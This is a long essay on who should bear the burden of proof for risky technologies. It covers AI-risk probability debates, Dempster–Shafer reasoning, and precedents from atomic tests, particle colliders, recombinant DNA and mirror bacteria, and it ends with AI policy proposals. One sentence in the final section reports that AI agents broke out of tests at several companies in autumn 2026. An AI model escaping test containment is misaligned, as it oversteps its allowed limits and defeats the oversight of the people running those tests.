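Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that probabilities of AI risk lack "meaningful epistemic foundations". They add that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, so nobody can be sure whether some restrictions would reduce the risk or increase it. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong. In 2026, their list of their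 essays, *At a glance*, still included the 2024 argument among the foundational ones.

In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they allow for restricting an activity before there is clear evidence of harm, but say that doing so needs a stronger justification. In an interview that year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them.

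Other critics have attacked "p(doom)", the popular name for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which the *Breakthrough Journal* published in 2026, recommends examining possible pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind them. That is good advice, but somebody still has to judge how likely each step on a pathway is.

### Deciding without a number

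Governments have to make decisions about AI even if nobody gives them a probability of disaster, and those decisions often imply one. A government that rejects a precaution costing a thousandth of the possible loss is acting as though the chance of disaster is below 0.1%, or as though the precaution would not work. Other people can check the implied probability only if officials write it down.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay asked how they could know this if the future is so hard to predict, and why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

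The claim that restrictions would backfire is fair to question, because a lot depends on it. Restrictions that backfire are a bad way to prevent extinction however large the risk is, but if restrictions would reduce the risk, not being able to measure it accurately is not enough reason to reject them.

The argument from democracy is harder to answer, because a government, like a jury, may suspect something without being entitled to act on it. But the people a dangerous system might kill have not agreed to the risk, and they can ask the government to justify allowing it.

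### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also thinks that nobody can predict the effects of AI, but he concludes that people should go ahead with it. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He warns that destruction is much easier to describe than a coherent future, so the longer people argue about AI, the more pessimistic they become.

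In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had wrongly inferred "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that comforting. Alexander agreed that things might well turn out fine, and put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

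Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and rejected three. The first is that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, but this depends on the reference class. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, but by his count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by thinking of more of them. The third is that a danger has no chance of being real until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

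Cowen's essay also contains a better argument, which Alexander's reply does not address. Cowen thinks the long period of slow technological change and relative safety for Americans is ending with or without AI, so stopping AI would lead to a different unknown future rather than preserve the present. That future would lack AI's benefits, which in his view include help with other existential risks and keeping the United States ahead of China. He also supports alignment work and has funded some of it. He is therefore comparing two uncertain futures, not calling one of them safe. But to prefer the future with AI, he has to judge it less dangerous or more rewarding, which he cannot do while remaining radically agnostic.

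Cowen puts both kinds of burden on people who worry about AI. His post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) quotes a summary of his views, which says that these people need to make a more convincing case and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is "far from certain". The second complaint depends on some estimate of how large the risk is.

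Alexander's alternative is that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance, and that any other number needs an argument. This rule gives inconsistent probabilities when there are more than two possible outcomes. For example, AI could wipe out humanity, take permanent control while people survive, or do neither. If you give each outcome 50%, the total is 150%. If you give them equal shares instead, the chance of extinction depends on how many outcomes you list, as it did with Cowen's 100 possibilities.

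A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* noted that radical uncertainty about the safety of AI should moderate both optimism and pessimism.

### Asking about the evidence for and against

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The added questions are meant to keep ignorance separate from the forecast.

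He illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you want to know whether the next roll will show a star. The chance is at least one in six, and could be as high as four in six if all the hidden sides have stars. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the chance is one in three. These are answers to different questions, and someone who gives only the last figure hides that they have seen just half the die.

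Lohn uses a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. It divides 100% of a person's confidence between support for a claim, support for its opposite and ignorance, and defines two quantities:

Belief = support for the claim

Plausibility = 100% − support for the opposite

Suppose an expert gives 5% support to an AI catastrophe and 35% to no catastrophe, and leaves 60% unassigned. Belief in the catastrophe is 5% and its Plausibility is 65%. With ordinary probability, a 5% chance of catastrophe would mean a 95% chance of avoiding it, but here Belief in avoiding it is only 35%, because the expert doesn't know enough to assign the remaining 60%.

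To turn this into a single probability, somebody has to decide what to do with the unassigned 60%.

| Where the unassigned 60% goes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All to safety | 5% |
| Split in proportion to the evidence, 5 to 35 | 12.5% |
| Split equally | 35% |
| All to catastrophe | 65% |

Lohn's own formula divides the support for catastrophe by the total support on both sides, which gives 5/40, or 12.5%. Someone who assumes that AI is safe until proven dangerous would say 5%, and someone who assumes the opposite would say 65%. These two people agree about all the evidence and differ only in what they assume by default. Blake and Wesley disagreed in much the same way about futures that nobody had listed.

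Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 collaboration could give probabilities of catastrophe that differ 250-fold without disagreeing about the evidence for catastrophe. Both groups might assign 0.05% support to catastrophe. If the skeptics also assigned 49.95% to safety, his formula would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. If the concerned group assigned only 0.15% to safety and left 99.8% unassigned, the formula would put it at 25%. Nobody asked the participants how they would divide their support, though, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest they did disagree about the evidence. His example also shows that a small change in support can greatly change the probability when most support is unassigned. Another 0.1 percentage points of support for safety would reduce the concerned group's 25% to about 17%.

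### What the method leaves open

The 5% and the 35% in the example are judgements too, so Narayanan and Kapoor could object to them as they do to other forecasts. Lohn agrees that policymakers should be just as skeptical of them. Experts have also had more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief.

Combining several experts' estimates requires further assumptions. Suppose two experts with independent evidence put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and assign the rest to no catastrophe. The standard method, Dempster's rule, combines these into 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had left the other 85% and 80% unassigned, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

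Dempster's rule gives such a low answer in the first case because it treats 50% as neutral, so an expert's estimate of 15% counts as evidence against catastrophe. But if both experts started with a prior of 0.1%, they must have seen alarming evidence to reach 15% and 20%, and Bayes' rule would put the combined chance at about 98%. Dempster's rule therefore still depends on a prior here, even though it was supposed to keep ignorance separate.

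The theory also doesn't tell a government how to act when Belief is 5% and Plausibility is 65%. A fully effective precaution is worthwhile even at 5% if the loss is more than 20 times its cost, and isn't worthwhile even at 65% if the loss is less than about 1.5 times its cost. The decision depends on the default only between those ratios. But with Lohn's figures for the concerned group, Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is 99.85%, so the decision depends on the default for any loss between about one and 2,000 times the cost.

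A government could always act on Plausibility, which would suit people who agree with the title of the forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. But a danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100%, and so does the possibility that a precaution will itself cause a disaster. The rule could therefore forbid both AI and a ban on AI. Acting only on Belief could allow a dangerous technology, because the Belief that it is dangerous may be near zero only because it does not exist yet and nobody has been able to test it. Research can help by moving some of the unassigned share to one side or the other, but a government may have to decide before the results arrive.

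## Earlier technologies judged before they existed

Physicists and biologists have several times had to judge whether a technology was safe before anyone had built it. In July 1942, three years before the first atomic explosion, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and a few other physicists met in Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes the meeting as a major step in fusion research. Teller thought an atomic explosion might heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release more heat, and that the reaction might spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, because doing so meant exploding the first bomb.

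### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

A fire spreads only if the burning material gives off enough heat to light whatever is next to it. The physicists therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the reaction hot. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the fire goes out however it starts.

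Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this calculation in August 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. Where they were unsure, they assumed the most dangerous answer. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, for example, so they assumed that any two that touched would react. This gave the nuclei a target area of two barns (a barn is the unit nuclear physicists use for such areas). The largest area measured in related reactions was about an eighth of a barn.

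Even with these assumptions, the losses were always larger than the gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. If the true target area were an eighth of a barn, though, the gains would be 16 times smaller, and the losses would be about 26 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would also take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

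The three physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but stopped short of calling it impossible. They wanted more research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere around the world.

By then the Manhattan Project had exploded its first bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. Its physicists had judged the risk in secret and had needed to convince only one another. Arthur Compton ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his later remark that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than taking a chance on "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, wrote in 1959 that he would have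 stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. But it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out such a probability, since the 1946 calculation compares energies and does not give one.

Some physicists found this way of deciding uncomfortable. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether the bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought that any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. His greater fear was that the public would turn against science if it learned how little evidence there was.

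In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, supported the original conclusion, calculating that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and oceans with 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. The fear now looks unfounded, but it was reasonable to check.

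### A prediction that failed

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

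The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they supposedly expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to supply extra fusion fuel, not realising that lithium-7 would too. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also blames the lithium fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses lithium-7 as its main example of how a calculation can go wrong when scientists understand the underlying physics but model it too narrowly.

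Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject this explanation. If they are right, the best-known example in a paper about hidden mistakes in scientific arguments contains a mistake. The example still supports the paper's main point, because nobody disputes that the yield was about twice what the designers predicted, but it is less clear what the designers got wrong.

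An error of that size would have more than erased the thinnest margin in the 1946 calculation, where losses were 1.6 times gains. But that calculation's worst-case assumptions left room for a good deal of error. The designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, so their best estimate included no such allowance. Their mistake was terrible for the people near Bikini, but scientists survived to learn from it, which nobody could have done after a mistake about igniting the atmosphere.

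### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In September 2008, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. According to some theories in which space has extra dimensions, these collisions could create black holes much smaller than an atom. Physicists expected such black holes to vanish almost instantly. Critics asked whether one could instead last, settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

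Some of the critics went to court. In 2010, a US federal appeals court rejected a suit by one of them, Walter Wagner, because he had shown only a speculative fear of harm. The court therefore put the burden of proof on the person who wanted to stop the experiment. CERN had also accepted a burden of its own and published safety studies.

The simplest argument that the Large Hadron Collider is safe is that more energetic collisions already happen naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 teraelectronvolts (TeV), while CERN designed the collider for 14 TeV. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have destroyed the Earth long ago.

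But this argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close the gap with several arguments, each needed only if the ones before it failed.

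They first argued that the black holes should decay. Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation and shrink, and physicists have since derived the same result in several independent ways. Quantum mechanics also implies that any heavy object will break up into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law prevents these black holes from decaying. The black holes should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

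Giddings and Mangano then considered what would happen if the black holes did not decay. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged particles. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both shows that charged ones are harmless. Only a neutral black hole could be dangerous. But a black hole would lose its charge by much the same quantum process that should make it decay, so one that became neutral without decaying would be very odd.

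They then supposed that even this could happen. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and returns to normal beyond some crossover distance, which affects how fast a black hole would grow. If the crossover is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the solar system's remaining lifetime to grow to a noticeable size. If the crossover is larger, the black hole could endanger the Earth sooner.

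The evidence against a larger crossover comes from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even very fast black holes. Cosmic rays should therefore have left black holes inside some of them, which should have consumed the stars. Yet astronomers see such stars that are at least a billion years old. According to Giddings and Mangano, their survival rules out stable black holes if the crossover is above about 1.5 nanometres. Since any crossover up to 20 nanometres would be harmless, this leaves no crossover distance that would be dangerous.

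As in 1946, the physicists chose pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. They also assumed, despite growing evidence to the contrary, that most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, which would create fewer black holes.

The collider's experiments have run for years and found no sign of black holes. The Earth's survival since 2008 adds only a little to the evidence, because a trapped black hole might take far longer to do noticeable damage. The case for safety still rests mostly on the calculation, which physicists have to repeat for more powerful machines. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did a similar analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, about seven times as energetic as the one at CERN.

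### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without giving a number. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis that reports this remark, objects that such a tiny number means little because it is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

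Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had already turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A scientist who calculates the risk is really calculating P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the scientists' argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the scientists calculated.

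The table shows how the total changes with different inputs. The first row is their example.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

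A calculated risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ is no more reassuring than one in a billion, because nearly all of the total risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis. The same allowance for a flaw would hardly change an ordinary risk, so a calculated 10% chance of disaster would remain about 10%.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. These comparisons are rough, because particle physicists have more time to check their work than busy nurses do. On the other hand, journals do not retract every paper with a serious mistake.

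A safety study for an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, considered whether collisions could create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. The study put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

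The collider's safety argument did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. They corrected the mistake by comparing the Earth's age with that of other planets, and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

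This case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an argument on which the world's safety is supposed to depend. But the corrected limit was about 2,000 times lower than the earlier one, so finding the flaw did not make the collider look more dangerous. A flaw in a safety argument does not show that a technology is dangerous, because many flaws would leave the conclusion true.

The hardest number to choose is therefore the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments was flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a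 low figure without an argument for it.

A physicist could reply that 0.15% is already high for something with no positive evidence behind it. Even if the safety argument turned out to be worthless, we would still know that no earlier accelerator had hurt anyone and that the feared black holes depended on several speculative assumptions. The formula can't settle this, because the disagreement is about the prior, the probability of disaster we should assign before considering the safety argument.

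A second safety argument can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster if all the arguments fail is also one in a thousand. With one argument, the total risk is one in a million. With two arguments whose flaws are independent, it falls to about one in 500 million. But if a flaw in one argument means a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, perhaps because the same people wrote both, the total is about one in 10 million. This is why the layered approach of Giddings and Mangano is better than a single calculation of a very small number, and why Ord and colleagues praised it even though they wanted more analysis. They also recommended having a separate team try to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

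Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, they say, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. The collider was different because physicists had published theories in which it might create black holes.

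### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to work with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists pointed out that the bacterium he would probably use, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. If bacteria carrying the virus's genes escaped, they might spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment.

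In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that the danger was potential and that there was little experimental evidence for it. The pause was voluntary, but for a few months the burden of proof was in practice on anyone who wanted to do the work.

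About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few experiments were too risky to do at all. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into detailed rules in 1976, with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory with airlocks (P4). For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred one such strain, which needed nutrients not found in the human gut.

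These rules set a separate burden of proof for each experiment. Before starting, a researcher had to show that the experiment had enough containment, but didn't have to prove that recombinant DNA was safe in general. The researcher could then use the results to argue for less containment next time.

Experiments then tested the original fear. British researchers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and found that it soon disappeared from the gut. In a high-containment laboratory in Maryland, government scientists gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules substantially from 1979 and soon exempted most work with K-12. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The insulin has since treated millions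 of people with diabetes.

Outsiders also had some say. When Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt and asked a board of residents to review the plan. Most of the board's members had no scientific training. The board heard both sides for several months and then let the work proceed with some extra safeguards.

James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the alarm had been a mistake. In hindsight, the fear that ordinary laboratory bacteria carrying foreign genes would start an epidemic looks exaggerated. But biologists know this largely because they did the tests, and the pause on the most worrying experiments delayed their work only briefly. The tests also did not show that all genetic engineering is safe. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make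 a contraceptive for mice added a single gene to the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even many vaccinated mice.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a few biologists had hoped eventually to build an entire bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

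In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, they argued that such a bacterium could kill people, animals and plants on a very large scale. They thought that building one was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

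Their argument has three main steps. First, a mirror bacterium would have to find food. Most natural food has the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Second, it would have to survive inside a host. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments with mirror proteins show that immune cells struggle to break down these proteins and do not reliably produce antibodies against them. Third, it would have to spread. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

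If all three steps succeeded, the bacterium might behave like an invasive species with few natural enemies. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not give a probability. Even so, they recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

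This puts the whole practical burden on anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria. That is easier to justify than it would be for most technologies, because society would lose little by giving them up. Mirror molecules might make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue.

The graded approach of 1975 would not work well for mirror bacteria. Biologists could make a strain that depended on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, much as Curtiss did. But Adamala and colleagues argue that such a strain might be reasonably safe if handled carefully and still be a security risk, because once it existed, someone with modest training could remove its weaknesses, and others could copy the method to build a strain that never had them. They also doubt that mirror antibiotics or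 resistant crops could protect more than a small part of the living world.

People who worry about a danger may be more likely than others to become experts on it, but several of the scientists who signed this warning had wanted to create mirror life, and most of the group began as skeptics. That makes their warning more persuasive. But the 38 signatories do not show what biologists in general believe, since a biologist who read the same evidence and remained unconvinced would have had no reason to sign.

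Researchers responded quickly. *Mirror Life*, a Think Global Health article by two of the 38, says that to their knowledge nobody is still trying to create mirror bacteria. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Conferences were planned in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had begun their own investigation.

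Research that stops short of a living cell has been more contentious. Some scientists who work with mirror molecules think that mirror bacteria are too far off to justify restrictions now, and worry that the rules would hold back useful chemistry. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would be very useful for producing mirror drugs, but would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to building a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues want to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell. The two who wrote for Think Global Health acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the rules should be or how anyone would enforce them.

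Better evidence that mirror bacteria would starve or be killed by immune systems might persuade people to lift the ban on making them, while more progress towards a mirror cell might persuade people to extend the ban to mirror ribosomes. Someone who needs a mirror ribosome for drug research would lose much more from that extension than most people would lose from a ban on the bacteria.

### How often are such warnings false?

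Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. The most careful attempt to count these mistakes is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

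A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least about 67%) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In about a third, the danger turned out to be real. In another third, scientists still disagreed or lacked enough evidence. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the real problem was that a precaution might create a new risk.

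The four genuine false alarms were all American. The government had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return, tried to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976, and required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977. It was also slow to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs.

The flu programme began after 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill in January 1976 and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford's government set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people received one before officials realised no epidemic was coming. Some people died as a result of the programme, partly because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disorder.

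The belief behind this programme was false, but that doesn't make the decision a bad one. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Leaving aside inflation and the vaccine's side effects, a fully effective programme costing $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% for one like 1957, or 3.5% for one like 1968. The officials had good reasons to think the chance was higher. Their more obvious mistake was to reject, with little discussion, one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until they knew whether the virus was spreading.

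Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count of four real false alarms among 88 alleged ones shows that critics' lists are unreliable, but not how often precaution is a mistake. The 4.5% rate applies only to cases that people complained about. The list would leave out unnecessary rules that nobody wrote about, as well as most of the necessary ones.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an alarm was false. An undecided case counts as "not a false positive". Among the cases with clear evidence, about 29 were real dangers and four were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. The evidence on some of the undecided cases has also changed since 2013. Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones and brain cancer as undecided, but a large review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found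 no link between them.

Measuring how often warnings are right, rather than how often regulators overreact, would require a different count. Hansen and Tickner leave out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government ever restricted the vaccine, yet that claim was one of the most harmful false alarms of recent decades. Nearly all of the 88 cases also concerned ordinary threats to health or the environment, so they are weak evidence about warnings that a technology could destroy humanity.

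*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already reported the same numbers, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The agency's series of reports mainly covered warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. For an earlier volume, in 2001, its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. That is some evidence that clear examples are rare, although the editors had to decide what was suitable.

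### Calculation, experiment or neither

Physicists could settle the fears about the atmosphere and the collider mostly by calculation. Both dangers depended on a few well-understood processes, so physicists could assume the worst about everything else and still show that disaster would not follow. More extreme versions of the collider's collisions had also occurred naturally many times, on stars that astronomers can see. Such a calculation is more reliable when only a large error would change its conclusion. The two ranges in Giddings and Mangano's argument overlap by a factor of about 13, so a mistake like the one at Bikini, where the yield was about double the prediction, would probably not have changed their conclusion.

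Nobody could have calculated what modified bacteria would do in a human gut. Biologists could find out by experiment because they could start with weak bacteria and strong containment, and an accident at that stage would probably have been small. The officials could also have proceeded in stages with the flu vaccine, but they did not. The first atomic bomb could not be tested this way, because physicists would have had the same question about whether a slightly smaller explosion could ignite the air.

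Mirror bacteria are harder to judge in advance than any of these earlier technologies. Living things and ecosystems are too complicated for a calculation like the 1946 one, and evolution cannot turn ordinary life into mirror life one step at a time, so there is no natural record. A full experiment would require creating the organism, and the knowledge of how to make it could then spread.

Researchers can still answer part of the question without building a mirror bacterium. For the worst case to happen, mirror bacteria would have to feed themselves, survive in their hosts and spread, and researchers can study parts of each step with mirror molecules or ordinary bacteria. Strong evidence that any one step would fail would make the catastrophe much less likely. That evidence would have to cover more than one strain, though, because Adamala and colleagues expect that genetic engineers could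 give a mirror bacterium the ability to eat ordinary sugar. A finding that the first mirror bacteria would starve might therefore be weak evidence about later ones.

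## Who must prove what in AI policy

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did not want anyone to build them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. In October 2025 an open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, proposed a similar rule for AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental work. Others want the burden of proof to stay on whoever proposes a restriction, and AI companies have suggested arrangements in between.

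Most of the detailed proposals date from autumn 2026, after AI agents broke out of tests at several companies. A British MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In September, OpenAI published guidelines for its own training runs, and on 30 November it published a proposal for the whole industry. On the same day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined laws he wants the US Congress to pass. Six technology companies had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. The table compares these with *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor.

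| Proposal | Who must show something | What they must show | To what standard | Who judges | If they don't show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Anyone who wants to build it | That it will be safe and controllable, and that the public wants it | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified | The ban stays |
| UK bill | Nobody, because the ban is outright | – | – | The government decides which "precursors" to restrict | The ban applies anyway |
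| OpenAI's training guidelines | The team training a model | That its safeguards are good enough | A structured argument with evidence | OpenAI's senior leaders, each with a veto | The training run stops |
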